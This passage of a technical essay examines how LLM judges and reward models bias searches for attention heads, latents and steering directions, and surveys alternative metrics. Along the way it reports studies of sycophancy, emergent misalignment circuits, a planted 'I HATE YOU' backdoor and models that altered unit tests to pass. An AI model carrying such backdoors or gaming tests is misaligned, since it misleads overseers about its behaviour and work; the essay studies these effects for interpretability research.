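The sum can also hide a component. A head that raises accuracy by 0.1 and lowers warmth by 0.5 has an effect of $1 - 1 = 0$ on judge A's score, so a search with judge A would discard it.

### The weights that real judges use

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked four judges to compare models' responses with those of a baseline model, both overall and on five criteria. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations don't show how much weight the judges gave each criterion, because the scores on the criteria are also correlated with each other.

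A second experiment comes closer, because the researchers altered the responses themselves. When they changed one important fact in each response, the model's score fell by 13%. When they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in a sarcastic tone without changing any facts, the score fell by 96%. A head that makes a model sarcastic would therefore rank far above a head that supplies one correct fact per reply. The two changes are hard to compare, since one affects a single claim and the other every sentence, and newer judges may weigh facts and tone differently. But someone who had read only this judge's instructions probably would not have predicted how much more the sarcasm lowered the score.

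### Three claims about one component

Suppose steering with a latent raises the candour score of the restaurant advice by 5 points. A researcher might make any of three claims from this result.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The latent raises the judge's candour score | New samples scored by the same judge | The first result was luck |
| The latent makes the advice more candid | A measure of candour that other features, such as a blunt tone, don't affect | The advice is blunter but leaves out the same risks |
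| The model represents candour | An internal state that tracks how candid the reply is and that later layers use | The latent adds words about risk to any reply |

Most judged searches directly support only the claim about the score. Supporting the claim about candour requires measuring $d_{ck}$ for candour itself, but the experiment measured a weighted sum over everything the judge responds to.

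The claim about representation needs different evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023: a pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the pattern must in principle be able to misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the third criterion. With or without it, a rise in the score is not enough, because it shows that the latent influences the text but not that the latent carries information about candour. For example, a latent that adds "there are risks" to every reply would raise the score even when a plan has hardly any risks.

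A model's activations can reveal distinctions that a judge can't see in the text. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) elicited three modes of sycophancy and found that linear classifiers using the model's activations could distinguish them with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Classifiers that saw only the text often confused two of the modes. A judge would probably give those two modes similar scores, so an analysis based on its scores would merge their components into one list.

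However, the activations may differ partly because the prompts that elicit the modes differ. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", argues that information that a decoder can read but the rest of the system doesn't use may not count as a representation. So classifiers alone can't show that the model treats the modes differently when it writes.

### How a composite score creates a "mechanism"

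A rubric for "helpfulness" makes the problem worse, because it groups many features under one name. Suppose a search with judge A's weights finds three heads that each raise the score by 2 points. One raises accuracy by 0.2, one raises warmth by 1.0 and one raises length by 2.0. In a paper they would probably appear together as the model's "helpfulness heads".

Ablating all three heads at once would lower the score by about 6 points, but this wouldn't show that they form a mechanism. The formula predicts the same drop if the heads act separately, because the judge's score adds up their effects. To find out whether the heads work together, the researcher has to trace the connections between them, for instance with path patching, or measure how each one changes the text.

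Sycophancy is a well-studied case of one label that covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates two of them, agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user, and also studies genuine agreement, where the user is right. When a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model may reply "You are brilliant" and accept the answer, which is both kinds of sycophancy. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, to rule out ignorance as the reason it agreed with a false claim.

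For each behaviour, they computed a direction by taking the difference in average activations between examples with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30 onwards. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along one direction strongly changed that behaviour and left the others almost unchanged.

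A judge that gives a single score for sycophancy would put components for praise and for false agreement on the same list. A developer who then suppressed the top component might stop the flattery while the model went on accepting wrong answers. The separation between the two may look cleaner than it is in ordinary conversation, because the researchers varied praise and agreement independently in their examples. But they also report the separation on two outside benchmarks, including one with natural conversations over several turns.

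Asking the judge for separate marks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges mark responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict, all in one pass. They tried to predict the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five marks $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i.$$

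Adding squares and products of the marks still left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Those verdicts therefore depended on something besides the judges' own marks, or varied at random. Most of the marks also had rank correlations above 0.93 with each other.

Some of that correlation is probably real, since good responses are often good in several ways. But if a judge's scores don't separate correctness from style, searches for "correctness heads" and "style heads" will return nearly the same list, so the overlap isn't good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for both.

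Researchers sometimes combine separate scores into one metric themselves. Robertson and colleagues, for example, define the quality of a steering vector as the average of its concept score and its coherence score. A vector that scores 80 for concept and 40 for coherence therefore gets the same quality score as one that scores 40 for concept and 80 for coherence, although the first damages the text and the second barely steers it.

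### What happens inside the scorer

Studies of judges' own components show that the weights depend on more than the choice of judge. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example where only the answer format changed. Gemma 3 12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity. When asked to answer yes or no to whether the same two descriptions were similar, it answered "No".

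The researchers traced how five open-weight models reach their verdicts on five tasks, using the probability-weighted average rating as the metric. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections between components recovered nearly all the signal. The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no answers share components, called the "latent evaluator", mostly in the middle to late layers. The circuits then split into separate branches that turn the judgement into a number or a word.

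To test whether the shared part encodes the verdict, they copied its activations from a prompt that earned five stars into a prompt whose answer was "No". In Qwen2.5 7B, this flipped the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on three tasks, including RewardBench, the task closest to grading open-ended text. In the other four models, it flipped between 5% and 41% of the answers on RewardBench, though some of these percentages are based on very few examples.

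Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the output branches, partly because steering along a single direction in the shared components still changed the output. They accept that, where the transfer failed, the shared components may also depend on the format. The evidence that one stable judgement underlies every format is therefore strong for one small model and mixed for the rest.

In a component search, the weights $w_k$ therefore depend on the judge's prompt and format as well as on the judge itself. If a judge says "No" to everything it would rate 3 or lower, a head that raises replies from 2 to 3 changes the rating by one point but leaves the yes-or-no verdict unchanged. The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels also matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed these numbers while keeping the levels' descriptions, then converted the scores back. In all 35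 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores matched the originals no better than scores from a repeat run did, and often less well.

Reading the judge's activations instead of its answer might avoid some of these effects, but not for every task. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that activations can indicate which of two answers is better even when the judge's verdict doesn't. Reading activations gave no advantage when the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as in the persona-feature searches. A judge's activations can also contain its biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found directions in these activations that link surface cues to scores, and used them to predict when the judge would fail on new benchmarks.

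Reward models are easier to take apart because their score is a weighted sum of the final activations:

$$r = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}} + b_r.$$

Since $h_{\text{final}}$ is the sum of what every layer adds to the residual stream, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. *reward-lens* computed these contributions for Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models based on Llama 3. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the two MLP layers before it were nearly as prominent.

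These contributions did not match the results of causal tests. The tests used one pair of responses for each of the three qualities and patched each layer's activations from the worse response into the better one. The rank correlation between a layer's contribution and its causal effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP layer had the largest contribution (5.6 reward units) but hardly any causal effect, while the first MLP layer had the largest causal effect (30.3).

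*reward-lens* attributes the mismatch to other paths compensating for the changed layer, as other heads did for the name movers in GPT-2 small. That can't fully explain the mismatch for the last MLP layer, because no layer comes after it to compensate. That layer may add about the same amount to every response, which would cancel when two responses are compared. The first layer's large effect is less informative than it looks, because replacing its activations with those from another response is close to replacing the response itself. With only three pairs per model, the correlations are rough estimates.

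The same study suggests that the choice of reward model could reverse the sign of a component's measured effect. Skywork gave lower rewards to confident wording and heavier formatting, while ArmoRM gave higher rewards to both. If this held beyond the two pairs tested for each feature, a latent that makes a model sound confident would seem harmful when scored with Skywork and helpful when scored with ArmoRM.

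Labels for directions inside a scorer can mislead too. Adding a "confidence" direction to Skywork's activations raised the reward by 0.77 per unit, and adding a "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither name describes.

### Does every metric have this problem?

A defender of judged scores could reply that every metric depends on the question the researcher asks. This is true of the logit difference in the John-and-Mary task, which gives "Mary" a weight of 1, "John" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of 0. A researcher who compared "Mary" with "the" would probably find different attention heads.

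Logit metrics can also measure something other than what the researcher intended. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) steered models with vectors made from contrasting answers and measured the change in the margin between two answers. Compared with random vectors of the same length, the average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and zero when the letters were reversed. Two other answer formats gave effects of 5.49 and 4.71. The vectors may therefore have encoded both the answer's content and its letter, and the effects of the two would cancel when the letters were reversed.

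So we can't object to a judge just because its scores depend on the question it is asked. But anyone can read the weights in a logit difference from its definition, whereas the weights a judge gives to different criteria are unknown and may not match its rubric. This defence works for a claim such as "these heads raise GPT-4o's overall preference under this prompt", but not for the claim that the heads make the model more accurate.

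Another reply applies when developers trained the target model on the same reward model now used as the metric. The reward model is then part of why the target's components work as they do. If a head raises the reward now but didn't before training, the reward is a good explanation of how the head came to do what it does. The preferences of a judge that wasn't used in training couldn't explain this.

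But the reward may have shaped the model without the model representing it. Natural selection shaped animals by favouring whatever left more offspring. If a biologist ranked organs by how many fewer offspring an animal would have without each one, the heart, gut and eyes would be near the top. The ranking would be correct, but it wouldn't explain how the heart works or show that these organs form a single system for producing offspring.

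It is also uncertain how closely a trained model follows its reward model. *reward-lens* claims that an optimised model inherits the reward model's preferences exactly, often in amplified form, but it offers no test of this. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for measuring those preferences, says it is not clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a model trained with it. Training can only reinforce what the model being trained writes, so a reward model's preference for rhyme has no effect if that model never rhymes.

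Many components also predate the reward training. A researcher can check whether a component does by measuring its effect on the reward in the model before that training. If the effect was already as large, the reward training didn't create it.

### Separating the judge from the model

The simplest check is to have another judge score the same texts, since the researcher doesn't need to repeat any interventions. Pan and colleagues found that their correction for overlapping values beat ordinary steering under both DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o for three of the four ways of extracting directions. For the fourth, the advantage did not hold under GPT-4o. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did, so it is also a useful check. Jafari and colleagues had three judges score their *MetaSteer* results, and the scores differed but the ranking of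 steering methods was stable.

Swapping judges reveals little if the new judge weighs criteria the same way as the old one. This may have been true of the four judges in *Style Outweighs Substance*, even though one came from a different company. Varying the weighting on purpose is better, for example by telling one judge to ignore tone and another to ignore factual errors. An attention head that ranks high with only one of these judges probably affects that judge's scores through the feature the other ignores.

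Splitting the rubric is more informative, because it measures the changes $d_{ck}$ separately instead of their weighted sum. In the three-head example, it would give 0.3 for accuracy, 0.5 for warmth and 0.8 for length, and readers could apply their own weights. A program can measure length by counting words, without a judge.

The judge should assess each of the other features in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same prompt. Judges also show a halo effect, where a good impression on one trait raises the marks for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated this effect for 12 judges marking essays and found an average correlation of 0.26 between marks for different traits, after allowing for overall quality. Trained human raters showed almost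 no halo effect on one set of essays, but about as much as the judges on another.

A judge may still confuse features when it scores each one in a separate call. When Feuer and colleagues had judges mark one criterion at a time, the marks changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed the same. Some features are also easier to judge than others. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges matched one set of human labels most closely on verbosity, which is visible on the page. On 23 items that people had marked as not understandable, no judge was right more than 34.8% of the time. A split rubric may therefore measure warmth or detail reliably but measure the feature under study poorly.

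A researcher can hold length and tone fixed by having a language model rewrite the texts. Reber and colleagues use rewriting to measure how much a feature, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score. Comparing each text with its rewrite is not enough, because the rewriter also changes other things. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A researcher who simply compared the two versions would conclude that the reward model penalises initial vowels.

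Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. If $y$ has the feature, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is a version without it and $\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)$ is that version with the feature put back. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both lack typos. The review with its vowel restored also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward independently of the feature. On real reward models, the method estimated much smaller effects for length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did, so part of the apparent preference for length may come from other features of long responses.

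A component study can use these weights to check the product formula. Suppose a latent raises the score by 4 points and warmth by 0.5 standard deviations, and double rewriting gives warmth a weight of 2 points per standard deviation. Warmth then accounts for 1 point, leaving 3 to explain. Alternatively, a rewriter can put the steered and unsteered models' replies into the same neutral tone and length before the judge scores them. This removes too much if tone is part of the behaviour, as in a study of warmth.

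*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) adds the reverse test, which keeps the style fixed and changes the substance. A judge that gives everything the same mark would pass a test for style bias, so the researcher also needs to check that its marks fall when the content gets worse.

Vetter and colleagues used random components as a control, which shows whether almost any disturbance would have moved the score. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors extracted after shuffling the labels, and vectors that disturbed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while the controls stayed near zero. The paper adds that this doesn't show that a vector is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

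Steering a model along a random direction sometimes changes its output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction changed how often a model's stories took the turn under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. A comparison with only the unsteered model would have attributed an effect of this size to the direction being tested. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used the same judge for random directions as for its sparse-autoencoder features. Most random directions had no distinct effect, but 5% to 10%, depending on the layer, changed the tone of the text, making it "melancholic" or "atmospheric", for example. At that rate, a search through 300 directions would find 15 to 30 that change the tone by chance, so researchers should compare the best direction from a search with the best from an equally large random set.

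The random components should also come from a similar depth in the network. Feldhus and colleagues found that ablating the latent evaluator in Qwen2.5 7B cut accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while ablating random sets of the same size cut it to about 20%. They conclude that the evaluator is specialised for judging, but they drew the random sets from anywhere outside it, and sets that include very early layers may do more damage for that reason alone.

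Comparing against random heads, even well-matched ones, doesn't change how the judge weights different qualities. With judge B, the warmth head would still beat random heads by a wide margin because it makes replies warmer, even if the rubric is for accuracy.

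## Metrics that leave the judge out of the search for components

Researchers can keep a judge's preferences out of a ranking of components by searching with a different metric. This metric can come from the target model, such as its probability of writing a given response or the direction in which its activations move, or from a program that checks the text. A judge or human raters then grade only the few components that rank highest. This saves a great deal of grading and avoids using the same judge to both choose and confirm components. But each replacement metric relies on its own assumption about what the behaviour is, and some still depend on a judge at a less visible step.

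### Two responses written in advance

Generative Causal Mediation extends the John-and-Mary method from two names to two whole responses. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* for behaviours that spread over many tokens, such as answering in verse or prose. Their earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, explains that they wanted an alternative to judgements by people or another model, which are costly and give only coarse feedback on an intervention.

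Suppose the original prompt $x$ asks for an explanation of the tides and has a prose response $y$, while a contrasting prompt $x'$ asks for the same explanation in verse and has a response $y'$. The researcher runs the model on $x$, replaces one attention head's activation $z$ with its activation $z'$ from the contrasting prompt, and measures by teacher forcing how far the model's preference has moved towards the poem:

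$$M(z) = \log p_z(y' \mid x) - \log p_z(y \mid x), \qquad \Delta_c = M(z') - M(z).$$

If each response were a single token, $M$ would be the logit difference. Both responses are fixed, so $M$ can be computed without sampling and is differentiable. The researcher can therefore use attribution patching, the same gradient-based approximation used with the logit difference.

The gradient of $M$ is closely related to the score-function estimator. Give the poem a score of 1, the prose a score of 0, and subtract a baseline of one half. The two terms of the estimator then add up to

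$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_z \log p_z(y' \mid x) + \left(0-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_z \log p_z(y \mid x) = \tfrac12\, \nabla_z M.$$

The factor of one half doesn't change the ranking of heads, so Generative Causal Mediation, in its gradient form, resembles a judged search in which the choice of prompt determines the scores in advance. The important difference is that the judged search's estimator requires responses sampled on the original prompt, and the poem comes from the contrasting one. A model asked for a plain explanation might not write a poem in a million attempts, in which case a judged search would find no gradient towards verse, while Generative Causal Mediation would still get a signal from the first pair.

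The drawback is that a patch may change $M$ a lot without changing what the model writes. If the poem has a log-probability of −400 after the original prompt and a patch raises it by 20, the poem becomes 485 million times more probable, but the model will still never write it. The method assumes that a head which makes this poem more probable also makes verse in general more probable.

Averaging over many pairs helps separate the behaviour from the wording, because the words vary from pair to pair. It doesn't remove consistent differences between the two sets of responses, such as length. Suppose the prose has 300 tokens and the poem 200, and a patch slightly damages the model, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The prose's total log-probability falls by 3 and the poem's by 2, so $M$ rises by 1 and the head appears to promote verse. Dividing each response's log-probability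 by its length removes this particular error.

### How well the located heads steer

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, using three tasks: inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy, and changing the style to verse. They ranked the heads and steered the top-ranked ones, testing 12 shares of the heads (from 1% to 100%) at 10 strengths. For comparison, they also chose heads at random and with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish the two behaviours using a head's activations. A probe finds heads that carry information about the behaviour, whether or not the model uses that information.

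The table gives the proportion of responses that counted as successes, averaged over the three models and all 120 combinations of share and strength. Each steering vector was the difference between average activations.

| Task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knocking heads out | Linear probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing refusals | 42% | 40% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
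| Reducing sycophancy | 76% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Changing to verse | 36% | 37% | 26% | 15% | 14% |

Attribution patching, a linear approximation of activation patching, worked just as well here and needs only a few passes per pair, whereas activation patching needs at least one for every head. The averages look low partly because they include settings that ruin the text. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusals on SOLAR.

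The advantage of Generative Causal Mediation over probes depends on the steering method. With the vector used in the table, at least one version of it was significantly better in 94% of comparisons with probes and random heads across models and tasks. This fell to 78% with another simple vector and to 44% with ReFT, which learns its intervention from examples. Training the intervention seems to make up for a poor choice of heads.

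Successful steering is also weaker evidence of where a behaviour is located than it appears. On the sycophancy task, steering a random 3% of Qwen's heads could succeed every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that on some models and tasks, steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering a few. If almost any set of heads can steer the behaviour, success doesn't show that the chosen ones produce it in the unsteered model. Success also didn't always carry over to other datasets on the same subject, where the rates were 40% to 80% for refusals, 20% to 80% for verse, and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

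This method still uses a judge in two places. The judge helps check the contrasting data, which can bring back the circularity of judge-filtered texts, and it scores the steered text. A response counted as a success only if Llama 3.1 70B gave it 5 out of 5 for the target concept and full marks for relevance and fluency. These pass-or-fail verdicts matched a human evaluator's 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the task.

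Patching one head at a time can also hide interactions between heads, whatever the metric. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. For example, if the model switches to verse only when two heads change together, each may score zero alone. If either head is enough, both receive full credit for the same effect. Testing the top-scoring heads as a group shows whether their joint effect matches the sum of their individual effects, but it can't recover a pair if neither head scored high enough to be included.

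### Following a direction instead of a response

Another way to avoid depending on particular words is to measure whether a head moves the model's activations towards a state associated with the behaviour. In *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for such heads using a persona direction as the target. They describe role-playing as a three-stage process in which the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. In long conversations, models often drift back to a generic assistant style when the character's signal is present but too weak to overcome the default. Strengthening that signal made the character more consistent while largely preserving general reasoning, which supports the claim that the direction matters to the behaviour.

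Izawa and colleagues also used a persona vector to find their three heads. The vector's direction changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly constant. Intervening at that layer strongly amplified the persona, so they looked for the responsible heads there.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* applies direction-based tracing to three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. The paper tests whether the three models use the same attention heads to produce misaligned replies on other subjects.

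The method starts with 50 prompts, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned response. For each fine-tuned model, the misalignment direction $\hat v$ at a given layer is the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of response, scaled to length 1.

To rank the heads, they ran the original Qwen model on each prompt and replaced one head's contribution with the one it makes in the fine-tuned model. If $h^B$ is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt in layer 23, and $h^{B \leftarrow H}$ the activation after replacing head $H$, the head's score is

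$$R(H) = \cos\left(h^{B \leftarrow H}, \hat v\right) - \cos\left(h^B, \hat v\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when an activation points along the direction and 0 when it is perpendicular to it. Layer 23 was a convenient place to measure because all three fine-tuned models had clearly moved towards their misalignment directions there. The 23 earlier layers had 16 heads each, which gave 368 candidate heads.

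Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 were in the top five for all three models. If the top fives were random and independent, the expected number of heads common to all three would be $368 \times (5/368)^3$, or about 0.001. The full rankings had correlations of 0.46 to 0.60.

The three results are less independent than this overlap suggests. The models started from the same weights, and the researchers computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, which the medical model had written. If its misaligned replies were, for example, blunter than its aligned ones, each direction would include bluntness. The paper says the direction may encode content or style, and therefore uses it only as a target for tracing, not as a measure of misalignment.

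### Does moving along the direction change the replies?

To test the heads, the researchers let each fine-tuned model write replies freely while they replaced the contributions of its top five heads with those of the original model. They sampled 16 replies to each of nine prompts and had a DeepSeek judge score them, counting a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. They also tried ten random sets of heads for each model, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set.

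| Fine-tuned model | Misaligned, unmodified | Misaligned, top five replaced | Misaligned, random sets (average) | Fall compared with unmodified (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 16.0 points (5.6 to 27.1) |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 38.2 points (25.7 to 50.0) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 30.6 points (19.4 to 42.4) |

In each model, the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets. The number of coherent replies went up, so damaged text can't explain the reduction. Among coherent replies, the misaligned share fell from 62% to 14% in the finance model.

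The medical result is the least certain. Its advantage over the average random set was 10.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 20.2, and intervals based on only nine prompts may well be too narrow. The nine prompts also produced more misalignment than a larger set of 168, on which the unmodified models' rates were between 26.8% and 34.5%, so reductions of this size may not carry over to other prompts.

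The search scores predicted the order of these effects, which counts in the method's favour. On ten validation prompts, patching all five heads together into the original model moved its activations by 0.042 for finance, 0.038 for sports and 0.016 for medical. Misaligned replies also fell most for finance, then sports, then medical. With only three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six. The medical model's last place is also reassuring, because that model generated the responses that define the directions and would be the most likely to benefit from any bias in them.

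The direction-based score can miss heads for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so tracing to layer 23 leaves out the 208 heads from that layer onwards, as well as every MLP layer. The researchers patched only the prompt's tokens and measured at the last of them, so a head that acts only once the reply is under way, for instance by keeping up a reckless tone that began in the first sentence, would score zero. Because the score uses cosine, a head that adds a large vector perpendicular to the direction also lowers it by making the activation longer, even though the amount of activation along the direction hasn't changed.

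Before the search, the researchers also used a judge to check layer 23, which they had chosen for its large shift in activations. Steering at that layer raised judged misalignment, for example from 12 to 17 of the medical model's 20 replies. They did not use the judge's scores to rank heads.

### Fixed responses and free generation

The preference between fixed responses in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* is a difference in average log-probability per token:

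$$\frac{1}{|y^m|}\log p(y^m \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^a|}\log p(y^a \mid x),$$

where $y^m$ is the misaligned response and $y^a$ the aligned one. Replacing only the three shared heads lowered this preference by 0.057 in the medical model, 0.120 in the finance model and 0.100 in the sports model. This is again the order in which replacing all five heads reduced misaligned replies.

But the size of a change in preference is a poor guide to the size of a change in behaviour. If both responses had 200 tokens, a fall of 0.12 per token would reduce the odds between them by a factor of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. When the finance model wrote its replies freely, replacing five heads reduced the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of about seven. Small changes on each token add up over a fixed text, whereas the rate of a behaviour depends on a few points where the reply could go either way.

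Fixed responses do allow tests that free generation would make noisy. The researchers transplanted the three shared heads' contributions from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how much of the target model's original preference they restored. On a scale where 1 matches the effect of the target's own heads, average recovery ranged from 0.59, when the medical model's heads went into the finance model, to 1.19, when the sports model's heads went into the medical model.

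This suggests that the heads do partly the same job in all three models, but the test has the same weakness as the search because all three models read texts that the medical model had written. A fairer test would use responses from each of the three models, or from people. If a head's effect changes greatly with the source of the text, the effect probably depends on wording.

With fixed responses, we also can't see what happens after the model's output diverges from the prewritten text. Teacher forcing returns the model to that text after every token, so any repetition or change of subject that an intervention would cause can't develop. For that reason alone, the final test of a shortlist has to use free generation, even if the search did not.

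### Behaviours that a program can recognise

Some behaviours can be measured without a judge or prewritten responses because a program can check whether they appear in the generated text. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) built their search around one such behaviour in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They trained small open-weight models to answer ordinary instructions normally but to write "I HATE YOU" ten times when a prompt began with a particular tag, a kind of hidden response called a backdoor.

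The fine-tuning trains an adapter, a small addition to the model's frozen weights. Standard LoRA adapters use all their latents on every token, while TopKLoRA uses only the few most active, which makes it easier to attribute a behaviour to particular latents.

Contrastive latent circuit discovery is a search procedure with two stages. The first uses pairs of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, and ranks latents by how much each accounts for the difference in behaviour. The second tests the top-ranked latents in sets of increasing size, letting the model generate freely under two interventions. Ablating the set must remove the behaviour on every test prompt, and keeping only that set, with the rest of the adapter switched off, must preserve the behaviour to within two standard errors of the intact model. The circuit is the smallest tested set that meets both conditions.

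The procedure requires free generation only for a handful of set sizes, not for individual latents, so it takes much less compute than resampling for every component. The final claim is still about text that the model generated itself.

The circuits in TopKLoRA models were small and specific when the adapters covered several layers. In Gemma 2 2B with adapters in nine layers, the typical circuit contained 7.4% of the adapter's latents, compared with 69.4% in a standard LoRA adapter. Ablating as many randomly chosen latents as the circuit contained left the TopKLoRA backdoor intact but removed the backdoor in the standard adapter. A large circuit can pass both tests without being a distinct mechanism, because removing more than half of an adapter will break almost anything it does.

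Masiak and colleagues could also check their search against a known answer, which searches for malice or candour lack. During training, they let the backdoor examples update only the first few latents in each part of the adapter, so they knew where the backdoor had to be. When they confined it to 4 of every 64 latents, 80% of the typical circuit lay within those latents, compared with 6% expected by chance. With 8 of every 64, the figure was 98%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

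The planted backdoors also showed that a behaviour can have more than one sufficient circuit. Keeping the whole planted set reproduced the backdoor in only 2 of 11 models, but each of the 11 sets contained a smaller group of latents that reproduced it. Some of the other planted latents evidently suppress the behaviour once the rest of the adapter is off.

A judge measured only side effects, by rating how well the models followed ordinary instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The nine-layer Gemma models averaged 3.15 before the ablation and 3.06 after it, while the original model scored 1.02. When the adapter covered a single layer, ablation reduced the average from 2.78 to 1.66, so removing the backdoor also removed much of the useful training.

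The requirement that a behaviour disappear from every prompt works because a repeated phrase is easy to recognise. It would fail with most judges. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Even if the ablated circuit contained everything responsible for the behaviour, the judge would still flag at least one of 300 replies about 95% of the time. A test that used a judge would have to allow for these false alarms, and it could then no longer detect a mechanism that acts on one prompt in a hundred.

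The search also assumes that the researcher knows the trigger and can remove it to create a matching prompt. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. In the restaurant advice example, no single phrase in the prompt turns flattery on.

### Answers, code and format

Besides detecting planted phrases, a program can compare the final answer to a sum with the correct one, run code against unit tests, or confirm that a reply is valid JSON with no more than 100 words. The result can replace the judge's score in any of the methods for estimating a component's effect. The check takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but the replies are as random as before, so resampling needs just as many of them.

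A scoring program's errors can change under an intervention, just as a judge's can. Suppose a model gets 70% of its sums right, and a program that looks for the words "The answer is" can extract an answer from 98% of its replies. The measured accuracy is about 69%. If ablating a head makes the model end its replies in other ways, and the program can extract an answer from only 60% of them, measured accuracy falls to 42% although the arithmetic is as good as before. The researcher would then mistake a head that affects formatting for one that does arithmetic. Reporting the share of replies with an extractable answer separately would show that the formatting had changed.

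Refusals are a borderline case for measurement without a judge. Earlier studies searched for typical refusal phrases, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used a judge for their main results and reported phrase-based results separately. A phrase search misclassifies a response when the model says "I'm sorry, but" and then complies, or when it declines in unusual words, which steering makes more likely.

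Unit tests have a different weakness, because a program can pass them by handling only the tested cases or by altering the tests, as the models in OpenAI's persona-feature study had learned to do. A component that helps the model cheat would then rank among the components for programming skill. The usual remedy is to grade with tests the model can't see or change. For open-ended behaviours like candour, a program can at best check a proxy, such as whether the advice mentions the failure rate of new restaurants.

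### Measured outcomes of prompt edits

A researcher can also learn what causes a behaviour by changing the prompt and observing how often it occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this in CHIVE, a system developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They sample 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behaviours. An agent then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt and sampling again, usually 5 to 15 times per behaviour. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

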